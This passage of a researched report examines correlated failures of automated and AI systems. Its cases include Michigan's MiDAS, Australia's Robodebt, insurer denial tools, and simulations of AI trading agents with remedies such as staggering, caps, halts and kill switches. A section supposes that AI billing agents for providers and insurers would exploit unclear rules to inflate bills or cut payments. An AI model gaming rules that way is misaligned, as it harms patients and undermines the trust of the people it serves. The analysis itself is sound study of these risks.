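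Companies could therefore share sales figures widely while competing retailers keep some variety in the forecasts they make from them. However, Lee and colleagues also warned that the bullwhip effect can grow when companies along one chain use different forecasting methods. A sensible compromise might be for each retailer to agree on a forecast with its own suppliers, as long as retailers don't all buy their forecasts from the same provider.

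### Ships diverted to the same port

Agents can also congest a supply chain without misreading anything. Suppose a strike closes a port on the day 40 ships are due, and each ship's owner uses an agent to pick a new destination. Port B adds one day of sailing and Port C adds three. Each of these ports can unload five of the diverted ships a day, and neither has a queue.

For a single ship, B is the right choice because it would finish unloading there after two days, rather than four at C. But if all 40 agents choose B, the port needs eight days to unload them, and the last ship finishes after nine. If 25 ships went to B and 15 to C, the last ship at each port would finish after six days, and the average finishing time would fall from 5.5 days to about 4.4.

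Buying agents from different providers would not help here, because any competent agent with the same information would choose B. More reasoning might not help either. If every agent works out that B will be crowded and switches to C, the last ship finishes after 11 days. Copies of a model had the same problem in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, when each had to give a different answer from its partner.

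The agents don't know how many other ships are on their way. A port's public queue may list only ships that have arrived, so an agent relying on it makes a mistake like that of a beer-game player who ignores beer on order. If the ports also listed ships on their way, and the agents chose one after another, the later agents would see B filling up and choose C. But if they all choose within the same second, even a perfect list will be out of date. In that case, each agent could choose at random, with a 62.5 percent chance of picking B. That would send 25 ships to B on average, and usually between about 22 and 28, and the owners would only have to agree on the odds.

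## Insurance and benefit claims: errors that pile up without a crash

An insurer or benefits agency that wrongly refuses thousands of people may notice nothing unusual, since many of them give up without complaining. The errors pile up slowly, without the visible queue that forms when too many ships head for one port. Michigan ran a faulty benefits system for almost two years, and Australia ran one for more than four.

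### From form to refusal

An automated claims decision begins with data, such as an application form, a doctor's treatment codes or wage records from another agency. Software then applies a rule, like the twelve-session test, or predicts something, such as how many days of nursing care a patient will need. If the result favours the claimant, the system pays. Otherwise it rejects the claim, or requests more evidence and rejects the claim if none arrives. The claimant gets a letter and can usually appeal, first to the organisation that rejected the claim and later to a judge or tribunal.

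A wrongly refused claim leaves money in the payer's account, where it looks the same as the saving from stopping a false claim. If managers judge the software by how much it saves, a flaw that refuses more valid claims will look like an improvement. Mistakes in share trading and stock ordering create a financial reason to correct them that is missing here. A mistaken sale of shares lowers their price, so other traders can profit by buying them, and excess stock fills a warehouse that somebody has to pay for.

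Claimants bear the loss, and each sees only their own refusal letter. A stroke patient denied a thirteenth physiotherapy session has no way of knowing that thousands of others received the same refusal that day.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are the main source of information about wrongful refusals, but they are easy to misread. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide many older Americans with their federal health insurance. In 2023 these plans decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval of treatment and denied 3.2 million. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

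Out of every 10,000 requests, the plans refused about 640, and patients appealed 77 of those refusals and won about 61. A manager who counted only reversals would see 61 mistakes, or 0.6 percent of decisions. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the true number would be about 512.

The refusals that patients did not appeal may well have been wrong less often, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Suppose 320 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 96 of the wrongly refused patients appeal and win, and 24 of the 680 correctly refused patients appeal and lose, the appeal rate is 12 percent and the success rate is 80 percent, as in the real figures, even though only 32 percent of all the refusals were wrong.

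The appeal figures alone can't settle where the truth lies. If people appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *w* of those appeals, then, even if every appeal reaches the right answer:

Lowest possible share of wrong refusals = a × w

Highest possible share = a × w + (1 − a)

For the Medicare Advantage plans, this gives a range of 9.6 to 97.6 percent. Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, and some appeals succeed only because the patient supplies a scan or letter that the first reviewer never had. In those cases the patient deserved the treatment, but incomplete paperwork, rather than the software, may have caused the denial.

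An insurer could learn far more by having qualified staff reassess a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. With 400 cases, it could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan eventually went further and reviewed tens of thousands of cases that nobody had appealed. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency was short of money at the time. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 crisis, and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

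A review found that 93 percent of the fraud decisions the computer made between October 2013 and August 2015 were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that appeals upheld only 8 percent of the accusations. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time. These people lost their remedy, and the errors in their cases were left out of the appeal figures.

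In August 2017 the agency announced that it had completed a wider review, covering more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and never appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of these cases, or 70 percent, according to WKAR (2017). That is lower than the 92 percent success rate among people who appealed, but it still means that the agency had wrongly penalized most of those who didn't. The comparison is rough because the wider review may include cases that staff had handled, and the agency was checking its own work.

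A lawsuit filed in 2015 alleged that the software sent people questions and then decided cases on its own. If it counted a missing reply as evidence of fraud, its measure of fraud was flawed, because an honest person might never have received the questions.

The agency said it would refund $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. According to the State of Michigan (2022), the plaintiffs had accused it of wrongly seizing pay, tax refunds and other assets. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state settled the seven-year-old case for $20 million, and that not everyone it had falsely accused could claim a share.

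### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, depended on bad arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. It was meant to recover benefits from people who had reported less income than they earned. Their benefits depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for evidence that it was wrong. The department demanded repayment from anyone who did not provide enough evidence.

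Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and issues a bill for A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

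If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year, the software would have got her income right. A test using only people with steady wages would have found no fault, but many people who need benefits don't have them. An analysis in The Conversation covered the two benefits that accounted for three quarters of those affected. It found that only 20 to 40 percent of recipients had any earnings while on the benefit. For the rest, averaging would count wages from another part of the year as if they had earned them while on the benefit.

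The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which declared debts based on averaging alone invalid. Some of these people may have been overpaid benefits, but averaging could not show which ones or how much they owed.

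#### Why it lasted four years

Some people appealed and won. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected income averaging many times, but the government kept using it. The government could comply with each ruling by cancelling one person's debt, while the software continued to apply the same rule to everybody else.

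Outside scrutiny failed for a different reason. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department that set benefits policy received legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. The government paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the government resumed it. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people of corruption.

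The longer a repeated error continues, the more people it harms. Robodebt wrongly claimed debts from an average of about 8,300 people a month. At that rate, abandoning the scheme in January 2017 instead of pausing it would have spared roughly 280,000 people.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and report them to senior officials. It also recommended that government publish the rules and algorithms behind its automated decisions so that independent experts can examine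 them. Either measure could have exposed the fault in the averaging rule within months, since it is obvious to anyone who applies the rule to a seasonal worker's income.

A 2021 settlement provided about A$112 million. In June 2026, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts, the two settlements and the related legal and administrative costs add up to about this total, so it appears to include roughly A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

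### Private insurers: what patients allege

Official reviews have established most of what went wrong in Michigan and Australia. The evidence against private insurers comes largely from lawsuits that no court has decided.

One lawsuit concerns PxDx, a system used by the American insurer Cigna. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If the allegation is true, doctors signed off on every denial but too quickly to catch mistakes. Cigna is contesting the suit. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

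#### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is a better-documented case. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about 6 million others in a database. The first patient named in the lawsuit, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

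The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appeals against the tool's denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. News stories often report the 90 percent figure as the tool's error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, the alleged rates would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. There is no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

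A high success rate on appeal is also not unique to this tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that about 95 percent of appeals over nursing-facility stays succeeded, compared with 97 percent for requests that naviHealth processed. The small difference suggests that, with or without nH Predict, either wrongful refusals were common or patients appealed mainly when they had a strong case.

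UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The newsletter reports, however, that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Suppose the target applied to each care coordinator's total, and one coordinator had 100 patients with predicted stays adding up to 1,700 days. That coordinator could approve only 17 extra days across all 100 patients, so a single patient who needed another three weeks would exceed the limit. Staff under such a target would formally make the decisions but could do little to correct the tool's errors.

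Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used nH Predict and faces a similar lawsuit. A patient who switched between the two companies might therefore have received the same prediction from both.

The UnitedHealth case is still at an early stage. Federal law blocked several of the patients' claims. The remaining ones are that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and that it failed to deal with patients in good faith. In March, a magistrate judge in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, how staff used it and what rewards and penalties they faced. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the order as a sign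 that courts may require companies to disclose how such tools work. But the order excludes nH Predict's data, rules and source code, so the patients may learn what the tool was for without being able to test it.

In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a wider group, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, gave the patients another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose new deadlines.

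#### The Senate inquiry and WISeR

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to the Minnesota court, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the strongest official finding about the tool, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth could also have become stricter for other reasons.

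UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth uses nH Predict for nursing facilities but not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so comparing denials across the three could help separate these explanations. If denials rose much more at nursing facilities, the tool would be a likely cause. If they rose by similar amounts at all three, the cause was more likely a general decision to deny more coverage.

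Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires far fewer advance approvals. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the number at under 400,000 in 2023. In June 2025 Medicare announced a pilot called WISeR that would extend these checks to selected treatments in six states from January 2026. Under the published design, private companies screen requests with AI, licensed clinicians must make any decision to refuse, and the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. That payment could create a flaw in the companies' objective, because a wrongful refusal that the patient accepts saves as much as a justified one. Medicare would therefore have to check unappealed refusals and penalise companies for the mistakes it found.

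### Agents or simple rules?

None of these systems is known to be an agent in the sense used here. Robodebt and MiDAS acted without a person approving each decision, but they followed a fixed procedure rather than choosing how to reach a goal.

| System | What the software did | Who made the decision | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Applied one arithmetic rule | Software, unless the person disproved the debt | Findings by a court and a Royal Commission |
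| MiDAS | Issued findings of fraud | Software, in at least 20,000 cases | State reviews and an audit |
| PxDx | Prepared batches of denials | Doctors, allegedly in about a second each | Allegations |
| nH Predict | Predicted the length of care | Disputed | Allegations, plus a Senate finding on denial rates |
| WISeR | Screens requests with AI | Clinicians, by design | Published design only |

The worst proven failures involved the simplest software. An agent built on a language model might have avoided the mistake in the Robodebt example by asking the woman when she had worked. But if its instructions were to treat average income as actual income, it would probably have made the same mistake with a better-written explanation. Agents could also make repeated errors harder to find, because each refusal could come with its own plausible explanation, whereas the debts that 433,000 people received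 under Robodebt all rested on the same calculation.

### Does one algorithm shut out the same people?

Robodebt applied one rule to a whole country. Some philosophers and computer scientists worry that private companies could do the same by all buying the same software. In 2022 Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an algorithm used throughout an industry could exclude a person from every opportunity in it. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned that shared models could make such exclusion systematic and reinforce existing inequality. If all employers use the same software, an applicant it misjudges can't turn to another employer whose software might judge them correctly.

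Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this reasoning leaves out the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though using different algorithms changes which ten. Even when firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up becomes the second firm's first choice.

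They also argue that variety among algorithms doesn't necessarily protect disadvantaged groups. If each firm hires one person and each algorithm has a different favourite, someone whom every algorithm ranks second could still end up jobless.

Hedden and Raghavan allow one exception. If firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work with different algorithms than with a single shared one. They set this case aside because it assumes that varying the algorithms creates extra jobs, which they consider unlikely.

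For claims, that exception is the normal case. An insurer owes payment to every patient who meets the conditions, and paying one valid claim doesn't disqualify another. The main reply to the exclusion argument therefore doesn't apply here.

Even so, the exclusion argument does not fully hold, because a patient normally sends a claim to only one insurer. If each insurer's software wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid claims, then about 10,000 out of 100,000 patients with valid claims will be refused, whether the insurers use the same software or different programs.

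Variety among programs helps when someone reviews a claim again. If all 10,000 appeal and a second program with independent errors reviews their claims, about 1,000 will still go without payment, compared with all 10,000 if the same program reviews them. In practice the two programs' errors would be partly correlated, so the number would fall in between. The same applies to a patient with a long illness who changes insurer and applies again. Robodebt's victims could not take their claims to another government, but the tribunal helped some of them because it did not use the department's rule.

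A second look also leads an insurer to pay more invalid claims. If two programs each approve 5 percent of invalid claims, their errors are independent, and the insurer pays whenever either one approves, it will pay nearly 10 percent of them. It may then raise premiums or tighten its test for everyone. If it had to keep total payments fixed, claims would be more like jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan's reply would regain some of its force.

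Hedden and Raghavan's argument about groups also weakens when there is a threshold. If every insurer used the twelve-session rule, all stroke patients who needed more therapy would go without it, however much money the insurers had left. Hedden and Raghavan accept that using a single algorithm is more dangerous than using several when every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, even if the groups differ.

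#### Easier audits and combined models

Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to find and remove when all the results come from a single algorithm. Someone who tested the Robodebt rule on a few seasonal workers would have learned about all 433,000 cases. Correcting the rule would also have stopped every new error at once, whereas 50 different programs would each need an audit.

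But this helps only if the people who can see the algorithm are willing to act. Government lawyers had identified the legal problem with averaging before Robodebt began, and the patients suing UnitedHealth will not receive nH Predict's source code. Outsiders can find a single hidden algorithm harder to question than several, because they have nothing to compare it with. If three insurers used different tools and one refused twice as many stroke patients as the others, the difference would at least raise suspicion.

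They also argue that one system can recover the benefits of variety by combining several algorithms into an ensemble. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms that shared the average of all the estimates hired the best people. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that all relied on one estimate did worst.

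An insurer could combine predictions of how long patients need care in the same way, although it would gain less if the predictions' errors were correlated. An ensemble would not correct a mistake that all the predictions share, such as one learned from old records of stays that insurers had cut short. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt whether ensembles are practical, since someone has to pay for the separate data and models.

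Competition is the remaining defence against wrongful refusals. If rival employers all overlook good candidates, a firm can profit by hiring them. Competition works much less well in insurance, because patients whom other insurers wrongly refuse are expensive to cover. An insurer that found these patients and paid their claims might gain a better reputation, but its costs would rise immediately.

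### Software on both sides of the bill

Hospitals and doctors have their own software for getting bills paid. In an appendix to their trading paper, Ross and colleagues sketch what could happen if AI agents worked for both sides. The providers' agents would write up and code treatments to get as much money as possible, while the insurers' agents would look for reasons to pay less. Some of this would correct real mistakes, such as a treatment a doctor forgot to bill. The rest would exploit unclear rules, and agents trained on similar data might exploit them in the same way.

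Each side's behaviour would then shape what the other learns. Suppose a treatment is worth $1,000 and most hospitals' agents learn to bill $1,250 for it. Insurers' agents learn to cut such bills by 20 percent, so those hospitals receive $1,000. A hospital that honestly bills $1,000 receives only $800, which gives it a reason to inflate its bills too. If inflated bills become more common, insurers may cut further. Neither side would necessarily gain, but both would spend more on processing, and patients might have to pay whatever the insurer had cut.

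Ross and colleagues suggest that better agents could make this worse because, although they would handle clear cases more accurately, they would also find more ambiguities to exploit. They have not tested this idea, and all their evidence comes from simulated financial markets. They say it is an open question whether it applies to other fields. Researchers could start by checking whether insurers refuse more claims after hospitals in an area adopt AI billing software, and whether the increase also affects hospitals there that have not adopted it.

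### Is mass wrongful refusal a systemic failure?

Robodebt and MiDAS only partly meet the narrower definition of a systemic failure, which requires a public service to stop doing its normal work. Australia kept paying benefits, and Michigan kept providing unemployment insurance. But a fraud office's normal work is to separate fraud from honest mistakes, and Michigan's office, which was wrong in 93 percent of its automated decisions, had stopped doing that. Australia's automated debt recovery failed in a similar way, since the government had to cancel the debts and repay what it had collected.

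Both cases fit the broader definition from Darius and colleagues more easily, since it includes slow damage to social values. Michigan accused tens of thousands of innocent people of fraud, and Australia's Federal Court linked some deaths to the debts.

The evidence on private insurers does not yet support such a conclusion, because nobody has established how many of their refusals were wrong. The Medicare Advantage figures do show how much the system relies on people not appealing. Patients challenged about 384,000 denials in 2023. If they had challenged all 3.2 million, the plans would have had more than eight times as many appeals, and patients with urgent cases would have waited behind the rest. AI agents that write appeals for patients could cause such an increase. They would expose many wrongful refusals that now go unnoticed, but they could also overwhelm the people who have to correct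 those refusals.

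## What limits the damage: variety, staggered action and halts

A shared flaw does the most damage when many agents have it, act on it at the same time, react to the effects of one another's actions and continue until somebody corrects them. Variety among agents means fewer of them share the flaw, and staggering keeps those that do from acting all at once. Limits and halts weaken the feedback between agents, and audits and reviews get the flaw corrected sooner.

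### Why firms rarely choose variety

A small numerical example illustrates Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring theorem. Suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three finalists. One finalist is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent finalist first 60 percent of the time and second or third 20 percent of the time each, and the two recruiters' mistakes are independent. An algorithm ranks the excellent finalist first 70 percent of the time and second or third 15 percent of the time each, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent finalist.

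| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives a firm a better chance whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 42.5 percent chance, compared with 44 percent if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss falls on whichever firm chooses second. If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires the excellent finalist 70 percent of the time. The second does so only when the algorithm ranked that person second, which happens 15 percent of the time, so the two firms average 42.5 percent. If both use recruiters, the first firm succeeds 60 percent of the time. When it fails, the second firm's recruiter judges the two remaining finalists independently and prefers the excellent one 70 percent of the time. The second firm's overall chance is therefore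 28 percent, and the two firms average 44 percent.

Neither firm can fix this alone, because returning to its recruiter would cut its chance to 40.5 percent. A regulator could require variety, but it would have to know how good the shared tool was. If the algorithm ranked the excellent finalist first 80 percent of the time, each firm would have a 45 percent chance of hiring that finalist, and a rule that made both firms stop using it would leave them worse off.

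Developers might add variety more cheaply by training several models on the same data and giving each customer a different one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines when this would prevent every model from failing the same person. Training involves random choices, so models trained on the same data can make different mistakes. If most training runs would produce a model that gets that person right, adding models lowers the chance that all of them fail. Under certain conditions, that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

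Training more models helps little if the data contain nobody like that person. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has a rare condition. A collection of 1,000 past claims has a 37 percent chance of including no such claimant, and then every model trained on it may refuse everyone with the condition. To cut that chance to 1 percent, the developer needs about 4,600 claims, however many models it trains. An insurer worried about stroke patients would therefore do better to find more of their records than to train ten more models on the old ones.

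### A test with simulated investors

The main quantitative comparison of variety with staggering is Kohli's October 2026 simulation of a few thousand clients whose AI agents invest their savings in 20 large American companies. Kohli generated the share returns by cutting real returns from 1990 to 2022 into blocks and reshuffling them. Each day, an agent checks its client's risk limits and trades immediately if they require it. It also updates its view of which shares will do well whenever the client talks to it, and clients do this more often after a large market move.

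Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30 percent halve them when their client has lost more than 15 percent from an earlier peak. Prices move in proportion to the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling pushes them down twice as far. The effect fades over the following weeks as other buyers appear. In the meantime, lower prices and higher volatility can trigger more agents' risk limits.

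Kohli's estimate of about two effective investors comes from three numbers. Sixty percent of the variance in an agent's view comes from the AI model rather than the client's circumstances. Of that part, 48 percent is common to all models, a figure based on Ross and colleagues' trading experiment. Two randomly chosen clients have a 66 percent chance of using the same provider, because one provider had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. The average correlation between two agents' views is then:

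0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

The effective number approaches 1 divided by this correlation, or about 2.0. If no two clients shared a provider, the correlation would still be 0.29 (0.6 × 0.48), and the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

Kohli measured extreme selling by how much the agents' own trades lowered the whole market over five days, using the drop exceeded in only the worst 1 percent of periods. The agents managed 5 percent of the market in these runs.

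| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Large random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Risk limits that differ between agents | −52% |
| Spread trades, a cap and different limits together | −63% |

Adding providers made no difference because an agent that likes one share usually buys it by selling another. When many agents hold the same view, they crowd into the same few companies. They sell across the whole market when their risk limits require it, and in Kohli's model those limits don't depend on the provider. If each provider set its own limits, ten providers would also bring ten sets of limits. Kohli's result therefore suggests that variety in opinions doesn't protect against market-wide selling, but variety in risk limits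 was the most effective single measure in the table.

Different limits help because they spread the selling over time. Suppose 1,000 funds each have $1 million of shares to sell, and the market can absorb $100 million a day without much change in price. If all the funds reach their limits on the same day, $900 million of shares lack ready buyers. If 100 funds reach theirs on each of ten days, the market can absorb all the shares. But some funds will then sell during small falls that none would have reacted to before. Different limits also do little against a fall so steep that every fund passes its limit the same morning.

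The best way to stagger sales depended on the rule that triggered them. For agents that sell when volatility rises, varying the limits cut extreme selling by 65 percent and slowing the trades cut it by 19 percent. For agents that sell after losses, slowing the trades cut extreme selling by 34 percent, while varying the limits made no clear difference.

#### When one provider fails

Variety matters much more when one provider's model goes wrong. Kohli gave agents false bad news for five days and compared each market with an identical one without the news. Prices fell by as much as 1.05 percent when the news reached only the dominant provider's agents, and by 0.19 percent when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. Kohli reports that the first fall was about 5.7 times the second, though the rounded figures give 5.5.

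When the news reached every agent, variety among providers did not reduce the fall in prices, which was 122 basis points with today's providers and 128 with ten equal providers. The three measures that staggered the agents' actions together reduced the fall from 122 basis points to 64.

Ten equal providers would also mean more failures. If each had a 1 percent chance a year of spreading false news, the market would fall by 19 basis points about once a decade on average. A single dominant provider with the same chance would cause a fall of 105 basis points about once a century. Most markets would withstand the smaller, more frequent falls more easily.

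#### How far to trust the simulation

Kohli also replayed the crash of early 2020 with AI agents managing 10 percent of the market. The 20 shares had fallen by 39.7 percent at their lowest point, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, to about 48 percent. With the three measures to stagger their actions, the agents deepened it by 2.52 points. That figure is based on three runs, with a margin of 2.63 points either way, so the remaining damage could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 5 points. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the fall slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so fast falls seem to be the main danger.

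This is one author's simulation, and its results depend on several assumptions. Kohli chose how many agents have risk limits, and the agents follow fixed formulas rather than being language models. Other investors appear only in the formula for price changes, so nobody can profit by buying what the agents sell too cheaply or by selling ahead of them. The 2020 replay also adds the agents' effect to price falls that already reflect real investors' selling that year, although the agents would presumably have replaced some of those investors.

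The benefit of staggering held up when the assumptions changed. Kohli varied 14 of them one at a time, including the price formula and the number of agents with risk limits, and the three measures cut extreme selling by 59 to 70 percent every time. They had no measurable cost to clients. A regulator could reasonably conclude that staggering deserves a trial, but not that it would remove 63 percent of the selling in a real market.

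### Releasing changes in stages

Companies can stagger changes to their agents, just as they can stagger trades. In a staged release, a company applies a change to a small share of its systems first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of its July 2024 file, which it treated as data rather than code. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, takes a broader view of what counts as a change. It suggests that trading firms consider retesting an algorithm after replacing a data feed, retraining a model or trading a new type of investment. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested one.

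Each stage has to last longer than it takes to discover an error. If an insurer gave the twelve-session rule to 100 of its 10,000 agents, those agents would wrongly refuse 80 stroke patients a day. But if patients take a month to appeal, an insurer that saw no appeals in the first week and extended the rule to all 10,000 would do so without knowing about the wrongful refusals. To find them within that week, it would need staff to check some of the refusals.

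A crowding flaw can pass through the early stages even if the company checks every result. Suppose the loop gain from a new trading policy is proportional to the number of agents using it, and would be 0.8 if all the agents used it.

| Share of agents with the new policy | Loop gain | Total fall from a $1 shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008 | $1.01 |
| 10% | 0.08 | $1.09 |
| 50% | 0.4 | $1.67 |
| 100% | 0.8 | $5.00 |

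Even with half the agents converted, the market looks fairly calm. The company would have to measure how strongly the converted agents react to price changes and estimate the effect of converting all of them. A gain of 0.08 with 10 percent converted already points to 0.8 at full release. The company would also need to know whether its competitors were introducing a similar policy.

The main argument against staging is that it takes longer. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, pointed out in June that attackers can study a newly released security patch to find the flaw it repairs. Systems that haven't yet been patched then become easier targets, which is another reason to patch the most exposed systems immediately and stage only the rest.

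### Limits on each order

Trading firms also use pre-trade controls, which check an order before it reaches the exchange. ESMA expects EU firms that trade by algorithm to have five kinds. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market. Three others cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages a firm sends. The fifth, a throttle, stops a strategy that keeps repeating the same trade. A working throttle might have stopped Knight Capital's router long before it made 4 million trades.

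A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries led to a review of firms' controls. Most firms had controls, but the quality varied. ESMA then wrote non-binding guidance that distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which a trader can override by confirming the order after a warning. Under the guidance, a trader should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces, and a firm that rents an algorithm from a supplier should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

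These controls limit what one firm can do by mistake, so they suit a failure like Knight's better than one like the 1987 crash. If 500 firms each have a limit of $10 million per order, their agents can send $5 billion of sell orders at once without any firm exceeding its limit. The stress test that ESMA describes also looks at one firm at a time. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice its own recent peak in messages and trades, but this reveals little about what happens to prices when everybody else is selling too.

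### Circuit breakers and kill switches

American exchanges have a market-wide circuit breaker that halts all share trading when the market has fallen 7 percent in a day. The halt interrupts the feedback and gives people time to find out what is wrong. In the Flash Crash, a pause of only five seconds in futures trading was followed by a recovery. Kohli considers market-wide breakers necessary but slow to act. Agents that deepen a crash by 1 percent a day for a week may never trigger one.

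A halt that everybody expects can also speed up selling. Suppose the market is down 6 percent and trading stops at 7. An investor who planned to sell in the afternoon may worry that a halt will prevent it, so she sells immediately. If enough others do the same, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. AI agents could make it worse by doing the same calculation in the same second. The effect should be weaker when the halt is short, because traders have little reason to rush to avoid a five-second pause.

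A kill switch stops particular software rather than the whole market. *RTS 6 Sept 2015* (2015), a draft of the EU's rules for trading firms, called for one that could withdraw all or some of a firm's orders, and *RTS 7 Sept 2015* (2015) extended the idea to exchanges. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether regulators need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for the Bank's simulation work and did not formally propose a rule.

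Regulators would find it hard to choose which agents to stop. They could stop only the agents that share a faulty model if they knew which orders came from those agents, but today they often could not tell. Stopping every AI agent would also remove those that were buying because prices had fallen too far, much as trading firms' own pauses removed buyers in 2010. The Bank's simulations could compare the two options by giving half the agents a faulty model and half a sound one.

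#### The work a halt leaves undone

Trading can stop for an hour without much harm to most people, but claims and orders keep arriving while the agents that handle them are off. The insurer with 10,000 agents handles 400,000 claims a day. If it switches them all off for three days because they wrongly refuse stroke patients' claims, 1.2 million claims pile up, and at least 98 percent of them have nothing to do with strokes. Staff who could process 20,000 a day would need two months to clear the backlog, even if no new claims came in.

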